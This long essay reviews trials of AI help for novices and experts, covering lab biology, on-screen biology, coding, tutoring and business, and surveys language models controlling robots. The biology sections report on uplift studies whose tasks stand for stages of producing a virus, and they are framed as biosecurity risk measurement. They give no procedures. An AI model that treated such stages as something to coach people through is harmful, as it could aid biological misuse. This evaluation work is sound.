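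Differences in feedback may partly explain why practice predicts performance so much better in chess than in the professions. They can't fully explain it, since Kahneman and Klein regard medicine and firefighting as fairly regular environments. But professional work usually mixes tasks that give good feedback with tasks that don't. Auditors who are good at checking unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Someone who has done such a job for twenty years may have had useful feedback on one task throughout and almost none on another, and a study that counts only the years will average the two.

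## Trials that give people an AI adviser

Trials that give beginners an AI adviser can show what they would do with an expert's written knowledge at hand, which studies of ability and years of practice can't. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer questions about almost any trade, and researchers can randomly choose who gets to use one. Having an adviser should help beginners a lot if they mainly lack explicit knowledge, but only a little if they mainly lack experience. An adviser can also fail to help because its advice is wrong, or because the person doesn't know what to ask or whether to believe the answer.

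### Novices in a laboratory

The largest trial of this kind on hands-on laboratory work took place in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the results. An independent statistician assigned 77 people at random to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The tasks stood for the main stages of making a virus, because the organisers wanted to know whether AI could help untrained people misuse biology. (The virus in the trial was one that can't reproduce by itself.)

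Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. They had safety training but no lessons in the techniques and no written procedures, so they had to work out the steps and materials themselves. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well by chance about three times in four (P = 0.759).

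With so few finishers, the comparison is very imprecise. One more success in the AI group would have made the two groups equal, and two more would have put the AI group ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The organisers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They later calculated that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to about 12%. The result is therefore good evidence against the large benefit they had planned for, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

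The separate tasks, two of which were not part of the core sequence, tell us a little more:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference for growing cells comes closest, with a P value of 0.059, which falls to 0.025 if one counts only people who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. However, the tests looked only for differences in AI's favour, which is a more lenient standard than usual. The researchers also compared the groups on four tasks after the warm-up. If AI had no effect, at least one of four independent comparisons would still produce a P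 value of 0.025 or lower about one time in ten.

Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who never starts a task also fails every later step in it, so a single early advantage can be counted many times. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimate that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They call the benefit modest, which seems fair.

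*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports predictions that 77 people made before the trial. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would finish without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%, while people with a record of accurate forecasting predicted 8% and 16%. Perhaps the virologists had forgotten how much they once had to learn, just as Collins's laser builders had never realised what their visitors needed to hear. But with only 17 virologists, the difference could also be chance.

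### Where the attempts failed

The results for individual tasks don't fit very well with the idea that the novices had the knowledge but lacked the manual skill. People traditionally learn cell culture from a mentor, because they need to handle the cells carefully and judge by eye whether they are healthy. Yet more than half of the novices with only the internet succeeded at this task, far more than the organisers had expected, and the AI group had its largest lead on it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey such skills better than text does, which would agree with the trials in which surgical novices learned to stitch from a video.

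Assembling DNA went much worse, and part of that task needs no manual skill at all. Participants first had to work out, on a screen, which materials to combine. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see how that had gone. By the original count, 60 people in the AI group requested materials and 56 of them asked for the right ones. Since only 12 succeeded, it looked as if 44 people had failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had asked for several materials, of which the right ones were only some, and had then used a wrong combination. The recount looks quite different:

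| The 77 people with AI | Number |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong materials or method in their last attempt | 31 |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% based on the original count. At the 41% rate, about 25 of the 60 people who requested materials would have succeeded if all of them had started with a workable plan.

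That last figure is probably too generous. People who chose the right materials may also have been more careful workers, so the other 31 might have done worse at the bench even with a good plan. The recount also relies on each person's last attempt, so someone who began with the right materials, spoiled the work by clumsy handling and then switched to the wrong ones would count as having planned badly. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the 31 would have done with a correct plan.

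Even so, planning errors seem to explain a large share of the failures, and they are the most interesting failures for the question of experience against reasoning. The data in front of participants contained the information they needed to choose correctly, and finding it took no hands-on work. A strong enough reasoner with general knowledge of the field could have worked out the right choice, but the AI models of mid-2025 often didn't. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, and they expect a new trial to find a larger benefit. This seems likely for the planning stage, but better planning alone would not have helped the 17 people who had a workable plan and still failed.

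Participants in the trial also took a test of nonverbal reasoning, and in the internet-only group, those with higher scores were more likely to succeed at growing cells. The odds ratio was 1.95, which would raise a 55% chance of success to about 71%. The odds ratio in the AI group was similar, at 1.84, though it was not statistically significant. Prior experience of biology did not predict success in the same analysis, but this is weak evidence because the organisers had admitted only people with very little experience. Still, good reasoners evidently had an advantage in a task that many people think depends on hands-on skill.

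People may also have failed because of how they used the AI. They typed an average of 23 requests a day, but 40% never uploaded a photograph, although the models could analyse images. By week eight the AI group found the AI less helpful than in week two, while people without AI had become more convinced that it would have helped them. Neither how much people used the AI nor how many photographs they uploaded predicted success at growing cells. The advice may have been of little value, or people may have asked most when they were having the most trouble, which would hide a real benefit.

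One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, points out that such a trial measures both what the model can do and how well participants can use it at once. Many participants may be slow to learn. They all had four hours of training in using AI before the trial began, which is little compared with the 156 hours they could spend in the laboratory. Letting a model direct a robot itself would remove the human user from the test but would add other difficulties.

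The main reason not to treat 5.2% as a lasting figure is the models participants used, which were mostly OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5, Anthropic's Claude 4 and others of that generation. GPT-5 became available to them about two weeks before the trial ended. After learning the results, the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed still expected only slow improvement. Their median forecast was that 7% would finish in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. Their first forecasts had been much too optimistic, and they may have overcorrected.

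### The same kind of help on a screen

Most models of the same generation helped novices a great deal when the whole task was on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten novices without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who could program, each worked under only one of these conditions.

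AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. (The researchers describe this as 4.16 times as accurate, but that is the ratio of the odds, and the ratio of the percentages is about 3.5.) On a test of practical problems in virology, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts without AI scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

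The contrast with the laboratory is striking, but it doesn't isolate the effect of manual skill. A novice working on a screen can finish the task by copying a correct answer, whereas a novice in the laboratory must still complete a long series of further steps correctly, only some of them manual. Active Site's participants also had to decide what to ask, while Zhang's started with a written question.

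One test in the on-screen study, a long design problem, is more revealing than the averages. The researchers gave both groups the published paper that described the underlying method. Novices with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues think that supplying the paper made the task one of reading rather than searching for the right knowledge. If so, a good document was about as useful to these novices as a good adviser. The evidence is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions to participants and the models refused some requests.

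The study also shows that novices can lose much of an adviser's value. On a molecular biology test, novices using AI scored only 25%, while experts scored 33% and the best AI model scored 49% on its own. More than four in five novices tried to check the models' output, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher. On one very hard general test, novices with AI beat the best model alone, by 28% to 21%, but a few participants had found the test's questions online.

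Always deferring to the models would have worked poorly in the laboratory, because they were often wrong about which materials to combine. Someone with experience of the subject can catch such an error, and someone with experience of the models may know which answers to distrust, but a novice has neither kind of experience. So experience can matter for judging advice as well as for manual skill. People may need a fair amount of knowledge before they can use an adviser's, in which case novices will benefit least even though they need the most help.

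The models may also lack some of what experts know. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tests how well AI models reason about laboratory methods, found that they were better at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence than at judging which approach an expert would consider most likely or best. This finding is only suggestive, because it comes from an informal reading of the models' mistakes. Working scientists seem to notice something similar. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. That could be because experiments require manual work, because they take a fixed amount of time, or because the AI's advice is worse there.

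### People who already know the work

In trials with experienced workers, the workers may know the setting better than the AI adviser does. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a METR trial in which sixteen software developers worked on large projects they already knew well. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI.

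A codebase is full of local detail. For example, a maintainer may know that an old version of another program depends on code that looks redundant. If nobody has written this down, an AI model is likely to suggest deleting the code, and the maintainer then has to notice the problem and undo the change. The trial's results are compatible with this. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) reports that METR attributed the slowdown partly to the extra work of reviewing and correcting the AI's output.

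But developers would also spend time on corrections if the AI wrote bad code for reasons unrelated to unwritten context. And someone who knows a project well already works quickly, which leaves less time to save. All sixteen developers knew their projects, so there was no group of newcomers to compare them with. Researchers could measure the effect of unwritten context by giving the AI thorough notes on the project and seeing how much of the slowdown disappears. Until then, unwritten context is a plausible part of the explanation, but how large a part is unknown.

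The slowdown may also be out of date. METR published a follow-up in February 2026. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, reports that the effect was much weaker among newly recruited developers, and that METR warned about selection and called the result "very weak evidence". Selection is now a serious problem for any such trial, because developers who depend on AI may refuse to take part if they have to do some of their work without it, which leaves the people whom AI helps least. The 19% figure describes a small group of experts using the tools of early 2025 and shouldn't be applied to newer tools.

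Running a small business also depends on local detail, such as what the neighbours will buy and which supplier can be trusted. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis and colleagues, describes a trial in which Kenyan entrepreneurs could ask an AI mentor for advice over WhatsApp. On average, the mentor had no clear effect on how their businesses did. It helped owners whose businesses were doing well at the start but hurt those whose businesses were doing badly.

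If the advice had been useless without more local facts, the stronger owners should not have gained from it. They must have been able to do something with it that the weaker owners could not. They may have picked out the suggestions that suited their street, had the money to carry them out, or asked about easier problems. Only the first explanation involves local knowledge. As with the novices, people who already know a good deal are better placed to use advice.

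### Know-how from records of experts at work

The opposite pattern appeared in customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a company that introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies to support staff during customer chats. Newer and less skilled workers improved most, and the most experienced gained little. The researchers think the assistant had learned the best workers' habits from records of their conversations and passed them on to everyone else. The demand forecasts seem to have done much the same for the weaker taxi drivers in Yokohama.

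This case was easier than the laboratory or the shop for three reasons. The assistant drew on conversations about the same company's products, so its suggestions could include local detail as well as general technique. It offered replies without waiting for the worker to think of the right question, and the worker could use a suggestion by sending it. Since the assistant had learned from people who had done the job, the case supports version (b) of the claim. Whether newcomers who rely on the suggestions become as skilled as experienced workers is a separate question.

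In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) used mathematics tutoring to test whether an AI model can also put such habits into words. They used a collection of 700 short exchanges between tutors and young schoolchildren, each ending with a mistake by the child. Inexperienced tutors had written the original replies, and expert teachers had later written what they would have said. The people who assembled the collection had also interviewed four experts and turned their explanations into a three-step guide.

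Cho and colleagues gave 320 of these exchanges, with both kinds of reply, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract the expert teachers' thinking process. This produced a second guide, based on what experts did, to compare with the first, which was based on what experts said they did. The researchers also had GPT-4o write a guide without seeing any exchanges, which shows how much it could produce from prior knowledge alone.

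They first had GPT-4o respond to new mistakes using each guide, and rated the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. The experts' own guide raised the average rating by 0.47 points over no guide. The guide from prior knowledge raised it by 0.43, and the guide from the exchanges raised it by 0.72. About 60% of the gain from the best guide was therefore available without any record of experts at work.

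The second experiment is more to the point, because it used people. The researchers recruited 500 adults who had never tutored mathematics and kept 456 after excluding those who ignored the instructions or failed an attention check. Each person read one guide or none, with three worked examples, and then replied to five mistakes. The table shows how far their replies fell short of the experts' replies, averaging the ratings for usefulness and caring:

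| Guide | Shortfall in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o, from prior knowledge | 0.48 |
| Experts' own account | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, from the recorded exchanges | −0.09 |

With the last guide, the novices showed no detectable difference from the experts, although the margin of error is about 0.7 points either way. The difference of 0.52 between that guide and the experts' own account is statistically significant.

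Nearly all of this advantage came from the ratings for caring, where the difference was 0.82 points. The difference in usefulness was not significant, and the two figures together imply that it was only about 0.2 points. The guide from the exchanges told tutors to begin by acknowledging the child's effort and to end with encouragement, while the experts' guide listed encouragement as one of ten possible strategies. A novice who follows the first guide will therefore praise the child every time and earn a higher rating for caring.

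The experts had evidently thought of encouragement, since it is in their guide, but they hadn't conveyed that they nearly always give it, or at which point. Finding this gap between what experts do and what they say is useful, especially from only a few hundred examples. But the pattern is what Collins calls relational knowledge, because somebody could have put it into words by reading the replies carefully. It is not evidence that people can use a model to put into words the kind of know-how that Polanyi thought nobody could state.

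There is also some doubt about what the ratings measure. GPT-4o gave the main ratings. It scored the replies it had written with the guide from the exchanges 0.68 points higher than those of the experts on whom the guide was based. Perhaps the guide captured the experts' best habits and GPT-4o applied them more consistently than the experts did, as Goldberg's models of clinicians did. Or GPT-4o may favour replies like its own. Cho and colleagues repeated the analysis with other models and had experienced tutors rate a sample of replies to check the criteria. However, no child took part, so nobody knows whether the higher-rated replies teach more mathematics. The second experiment also compared only one version of each guide, and four other experts might have written a better one.

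The method depends on a record of what the expert did. A tutor's typed replies record everything the tutor did, and a support worker's conversations record nearly everything. A laboratory notebook lists the materials and the result but not how the person held the tube. Video would capture some of that, which may be why the novices in the laboratory thought so highly of YouTube.

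## Reasoning models in control of robots they were not trained on

When a model commands a robot itself, the result no longer depends on how well a novice uses its advice. In SayCan (2022), a language model chose which of a robot's already trained skills to use next. Code as Policies, from about the same time, had a language model write short programs that called ready-made functions for seeing and moving. By 2026 researchers were testing how many such ready-made skills and functions a strong model still needed.

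The models in these tests have learned from a great deal of writing about robots but have had no practice with the one they are controlling. They are about as close as anyone can get to a good reasoner with no experience of the setting. A model may fail because it lacks experience, but it may also fail because it responds too slowly, misreads the camera images, or has an awkward *control interface*. The control interface is the level at which a model commands a robot, from motor forces up to instructions such as "walk forward".

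### Fetching a beach ball

In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each team to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the team that could use Claude, the company's AI model, took about half as long on the tasks that both teams finished. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot. The team without Claude believed false information from the internet, gave up on the easiest method, and eventually needed a hint from the organisers.

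The team with Claude made mistakes too. They told the robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away, a mistake that simple arithmetic would have prevented. They also trained the robot to recognise green balls, and it had trouble when a ball lay on green artificial grass. They could perhaps have foreseen this problem, but they found it by trying.

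In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved each step. Both human teams had completed four of these tasks: connecting to the camera, connecting to the laser scanner, writing a control program and tracking the robot's position. Opus 4.7 did all four in 9 minutes 35 seconds, while the team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the other team 361. A year earlier, Claude Opus 4.1 working alone had got stuck on connecting to the robot. Anthropic had made no special effort to improve its models at robotics since then, so a better general model did what had taken the human teams hours of trial and error. These four tasks don't seem to be interaction-limited.

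Getting the ball back to the starting point was harder. Opus 4.7 could move the robot behind the ball and knock it in that direction, but it could not control where the ball went. People steering by hand had managed this after some practice, by watching the ball drift and correcting their next push. Practice may not fully explain their success, because they also had an easier interface. They could correct each error as they saw it, while a program has to contain the corrections in advance. The human teams also failed when they tried to write such a program. A researcher with more robotics experience succeeded, which suggests that experience helps, though this was experience with robots in general and not with this ball. Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models could very likely do it with more time and more supporting software.

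### From motor forces to instructions

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) varied the control interface. It tested models from several companies, mostly in simulation, on simple balancing problems, a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a robotic arm.

| Interface | What the model does | Example of a result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Chooses every motor force or small movement | Completed 0 to 5.5% of arm tasks |
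| Programmatic control | Writes a program that chooses the movements | Several models balanced the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds |
| Reinforcement learning | Sets up the training of a new policy | Usually did worse than a written program on the simple problems |
| Policy control | Directs or corrects a policy that somebody else has trained | Completed simple navigation tasks and many more arm tasks |

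The arm tasks were kitchen jobs such as putting a plate on a stove. After each movement, the model received camera images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, and replied with seven numbers for the next movement. The model had to work out from the images where everything was. Each model made 200 attempts, and the best, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 11. Newer models were better at reaching and grasping the right object, but a mistake at any later stage could still make the attempt fail.

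All the models did much better when they supervised MolmoAct, a *vision-language-action model*, which is a network trained on robot data to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the supervising model could accept, change or replace it. But MolmoAct did better still with no supervisor. Mythos Preview, the best model at direct control, did worse as a supervisor than two older Claude models because it overruled good proposals too often.

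On three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone, the ranking changed, and Mythos Preview was the only supervisor to solve a sizeable share of them. So MolmoAct's training helped more than the supervisor's reasoning on familiar tasks, but general reasoning became useful where that training did not transfer. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each model made only 36 attempts on the new tasks.

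Direct control has improved since. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. It succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts, a higher average than any of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in 0.9% with the same interface. Since neither model had practised, the gain must have come from better reasoning, better perception or more prior knowledge. The results for some individual tasks are more revealing than the average:

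| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange the largest number | 60% | 5% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Stack blocks as instructed in words | 40% | 3% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 79% |
| Insert tubes | 0% | 59% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |

These are among the most extreme cases, and GPT-6 Astra also received written task descriptions, which the trained policies did not. Even so, the division is consistent with reasoning helping a robot decide what to do and training on movements helping it move accurately. Zhang and colleagues also tried GPT-6 Astra on real robots, but stopped after it repeatedly made unsafe movements and damaged equipment.

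### Slow responses

A robot that has to balance can't wait long while its controller computes the next command. Berman and colleagues estimate that a legged robot needs roughly 83 commands a second for real-time control. Models without extended reasoning produce one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow.

A standing robot behaves roughly like a weight balanced 70 centimetres above its feet. If nothing corrects it, a small lean doubles about every 0.19 seconds. At 83 commands a second, the lean grows by less than 5% between commands. In 2.5 seconds without a correction, it doubles 13 times, so a lean of a hundredth of a degree is enough to make the robot fall.

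If the simulator had kept running while the models were thinking, nearly every balancing test would have ended like this, whatever the models knew about balance. Berman and colleagues therefore paused it between commands, so slowness cannot explain the many failures that remained. No model ever got the humanoid up from the floor. Claude Opus 4.6 could keep the four-legged robot balanced by direct control but could not make it stand up. On a real robot, slowness alone would be enough to cause failure.

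Results from a paused simulator are weak evidence of what a model could do on a real robot today. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), for example, GPT-6 Astra completed 737 of 800 simulated episodes, but the simulator waited for each reply. The effect of pausing depends on the task. Berman and colleagues did not pause the simulator for the arm tasks, but a fixed arm stays where it is while it waits for a reply. A plate on a counter doesn't move either, so slow responses can't explain much of the 0 to 5.5%.

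Models can also avoid the delay by writing a program in advance, since the program then runs at full speed without them. This works only if they can write a good enough program for objects they have never handled.

### Not knowing where things are

If a robot fails because of weak perception, an exact description of the scene should fix the problem. Berman and colleagues came close to testing this by giving models a cursor that they could move over the gripper camera's image to identify the object at any point and get its distance. With the cursor, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten arm tasks rose from 6% to 32%. A depth map and a labelled outline of each object made little difference, although they contained much the same information. The models apparently had trouble turning a picture into a position, which the cursor did for them. A compass reading also helped every model steer the four-legged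 robot.

Some of the models' mistakes on a real robot were clearly visual. One model saw the target table reflected in a glass door and headed for the door. Opus 4.6 noticed a small bin but misjudged it as being off to one side, and steered the robot straight into it. No model completed a lap of the office corridors, because the models misjudged when they had reached or finished a turn.

Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, removed the problem of perception by giving Claude Opus 4.5 the exact position of every object. The model wrote a program, ran it in simulation, looked at the result and tried again. It solved 84.9% of 120 tasks from LIBERO. Berman and colleagues took their arm tasks from the same collection and also tested Opus 4.5, but no model in their study exceeded 5.5% by direct control.

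Exact positions probably explain much of this difference, but Tsui and colleagues' model could also write programs, start again after a failure and check whether it had succeeded. Repeated attempts are a form of interaction, and they helped. In one case, the model failed to pick up a bowl, and the positions showed that the gripper had pushed the bowl almost five centimetres before closing. The model worked out that the gripper should come straight down from above, and it succeeded on the fifth attempt. Tsui and colleagues first limited the model to ten attempts per task, and it failed at 35 tasks. It solved 17 of those when they removed the limit.

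On another collection of 50 tabletop tasks, called MetaWorld, the same model scored 96% with barely more than one attempt per task on average. A model that knows exactly where everything is may therefore need almost no practice for simple jobs. (MetaWorld is public, so the model may have seen solutions during training.)

Part of GPT-6 Astra's trouble with precise tasks also came from perception. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, raised its score on a selection of RoboDojo episodes from 29.7 to 50.3 out of 100 without training it. Keeping all the earlier images in view and stopping each movement after 0.8 seconds, so that the model could look again, raised the score to 38.0. They then added force readings, estimated distances, and a tool for running code, which the model used almost entirely to calculate positions from the images. The estimated distances were wrong by tens of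 centimetres, but they showed which objects were nearer, and the gripper closed on nothing 16 times in 42 episodes, down from 41. On one arrangement of the tube task, the score rose from 40 to 100 once the model could calculate positions. Adding records of earlier episodes made no clear difference.

On that arrangement, at least, GPT-6 Astra needed a better way to find the holes, although someone who had seen only the first results might have concluded that it needed practice at inserting tubes.

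### Inserting pegs and plugs

Some tasks remained difficult even with exact positions. Tsui and colleagues' model never inserted a peg into a hole in any of the five arrangements they tried, though it averaged about 26 attempts on the group of hard tasks that included this one. A policy trained on 100 demonstrations, also with exact positions, succeeded 38% of the time, so the cause was neither perception nor the simulated arm.

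Tsui and colleagues blame a mismatch between reasoning, which takes seconds, and fine control, which takes milliseconds. But the program did not have to wait for the model as it ran, so slow reasoning is at most an indirect cause. The model may have lacked information about how a peg behaves when it catches the edge of a hole, or it may have had that information but no command precise enough to deal with the problem. The demonstrations could have supplied the missing information or made up for the lack of a precise command.

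*ACE-CaP-0* (2026) describes what happened when a model could practise a similar task on a real robot. The task was to plug in a charger. During development, the model could run its program on the robot, ask a person for advice or a demonstration, and revise the program. People would reset the scene for it up to ten times. The researchers then froze the program and ran it 30 times without the model, under several conditions:

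| Help available during development | Success of the finished program |
|---|---|
| Real trials, with written advice on request | 60% |
| Real trials, with advice and video of human hands on request | 73% |
| Real trials, with advice and robot demonstrations on request | 87% |
| Real trials, with the same advice and robot demonstrations at the start | 53% |
| Robot demonstrations at the start, then practice in simulation only | 0% |
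| Real trials, with advice, robot demonstrations and simulation on request | 100% |

The program that the model had refined only in simulation failed before it reached the socket, because it couldn't grasp the plug. Simulated images were cleaner than real ones, and the real depth camera, unlike the simulated one, couldn't detect very close objects. The program probably relied on measurements that the real camera didn't supply. A model can miss this kind of local detail however well it reasons. A note saying that the camera doesn't work at short range might have prevented the failure, so the case fits version (b) of the claim.

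The same demonstrations helped much more when the model could request them as problems arose than when it received them all at the start. Perhaps the model, like Collins's laser builders, could not tell which details mattered until it had tried and failed. However, the researchers developed only one program under each condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Running the finished program 30 times shows how reliable it is, but not whether developing it again would have produced a similar result.

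With the full method, the model wrote programs for eight real tasks, including a shoe handover between two arms, and the programs succeeded in 221 of 240 runs. These models can therefore handle insertion, but success required real trials and demonstrations.

Practice in simulation can transfer to a real robot when the model depends less on simulated camera images. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write programs for stacking cubes in simulation. Its success rate on a real robot rose from 12% to 76%. The model had learned to combine functions for seeing and moving that worked both in simulation and on the real robot, so it did not have to rely directly on how the simulated images looked.

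### Experience built into the tools

Ready-made functions also contain the experience of the engineers who wrote them. Fu and colleagues measured how much models depend on that experience by gradually removing it. They asked 12 models to write programs for seven tasks, such as lifting a cube or wiping up a spill. At first the models could call functions that did a large part of the job. Later they had only basic ones, such as functions that find an object in an image or calculate joint angles. Success fell as the functions became more basic, partly because the programs contained more coding errors.

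Programs by human experts succeeded 88.5% of the time with the basic functions, and no model matched this on its first attempt. But the comparison favours the experts, who had at least two years' experience of programming robots and could test and correct their programs until they worked. The models had to write theirs without testing them. When Fu and colleagues gave a system of several models further attempts, descriptions of what had changed, and nine helper functions taken from earlier successful programs, it matched or beat the experts on four of the seven tasks, so much of the models' apparent lack of skill was a lack of feedback and reusable code. Fu and colleagues still found this approach unreliable for insertion and pouring, which need continuous correction during contact.

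Showing a model the camera image after each attempt lowered its success rate compared with showing it only the program's printed output. A second model's written description of the changes in the image worked better than either. The models had to identify what had gone wrong before they could learn from it, and the second model helped with this.

The software around a model, known as its *harness*, supplies its tools, memory and feedback, and can change the result as much as the choice of model does. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Words to World*, tested several models in five harnesses on 11 kinds of task, a collection they call W2W-Bench. They present it as a test of acting in the physical world, but much of it runs in simulation, and one task consists of answering questions about a 20-page document. These are some of the larger differences for a single model:

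| Task | Model | Best harness | Worst harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building with LEGO | GPT-6 Astra | 50% | 10% |
| Building with LEGO | Claude Opus 5 | 25% | 0% |
| Designing a working LEGO structure | GPT-5.6 Sol | 80% | 20% |
| Running a simulated smart home | Claude Opus 5 | 94% | 45% |

Each system attempted only 10 to 30 cases of each task, so some of these gaps could be due to chance. With ten cases, 50% against 10% is five successes against one. But if even half of the difference is real, a low score in one harness is poor evidence that a model lacks experience or reasoning ability.

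In LEGO building, the models had trouble both with seeing errors and with deciding when to look. They missed misalignments of a few millimetres, even from several viewpoints, and the bricks then failed to lock together. In one case, when two joined bricks had drifted by about 21 millimetres, GPT-6 Astra dismissed this as minor settling and kept using the old coordinates. In a separate task of identifying partly hidden objects, the models did not take more views when more of the object was hidden. An agent that stops looking too soon gains little experience from each attempt, and practice alone may not correct this.

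### Thinking longer and trying again

Berman and colleagues found that giving models more time to reason mostly didn't improve their control of robots, which suggests that weak reasoning wasn't what held them back. Larger reasoning budgets had little effect on how well Claude models controlled the arm, and newer models did slightly worse on the simple balancing problems when they reasoned more. One exception was Mythos Preview directing a trained walking policy. Its navigation score rose from 40 to 54 out of 100 between the lowest and highest settings that let it decide how much to reason. But Opus 4.6's scores with no reasoning, with a fixed budget and at the highest of those settings were within three points of each other.

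A larger budget gives a model more time to think but doesn't make it a better reasoner, so these results don't show that reasoning ability is unimportant. They fit the evidence on perception, because a model that has misjudged a distance doesn't correct the error by thinking longer.

Newer models improved much more than older ones over repeated attempts at two tasks, balancing a pendulum and playing a pinball-like game in which the model uses flippers to keep a ball in the air. Berman and colleagues invented the game so that no model could have met it in training. Older and newer models scored about the same on their first attempts at both tasks, except that Mythos Preview often started well on the pendulum. In terms of the comparison proposed at the start, the gain from greater ability, P(r′, e) − P(r, e), was close to zero with no experience and grew as experience increased. Better reasoning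 seems to have let the models learn more from experience, but it did not replace experience here.

The improvement may also be due to chance, because Berman and colleagues compare each model's average first attempt with its average best one. A player who never learns but succeeds at random on one attempt in five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A model whose results vary more will therefore have a better best attempt even if it learns nothing. However, the models changed strategy after failures, which suggests that learning explains at least part of the improvement.

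The models learned only a limited amount from practice. In one test, a model had to plan a walking robot's whole route from a map, without a camera. In an L-shaped corridor, Mythos Preview did well after a single practice run, and other models improved over several. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded even after twenty runs. The models also seemed to rely mainly on recent events. When Berman and colleagues deleted most of the history of a robot-arm task, keeping only the first ten turns and the latest six or twelve, only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse.

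### Are the limits receding?

The MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, argues that researchers have underestimated language models as robot controllers. The usual objections were that the models respond too slowly, have a poor sense of space, and don't understand physical causes well enough. Isola thinks these limits are "starting to melt away" in newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable. He concedes that robots run by language models still perform far worse than dedicated ones. He also concedes that delays between commands are still long and that such control may be less reliable than established systems, but he expects these two problems to be solvable.

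The later evidence supports him best on the sense of space, where better models and simple aids have both produced large gains. It is less clear that models have become fast enough. Writing programs in advance avoids the delay, but only for tasks the model can plan for. His concession about dedicated systems is too strong for the RoboDojo average, where GPT-6 Astra beat every trained policy on the leaderboard. It does hold for tasks like building towers and inserting tubes.

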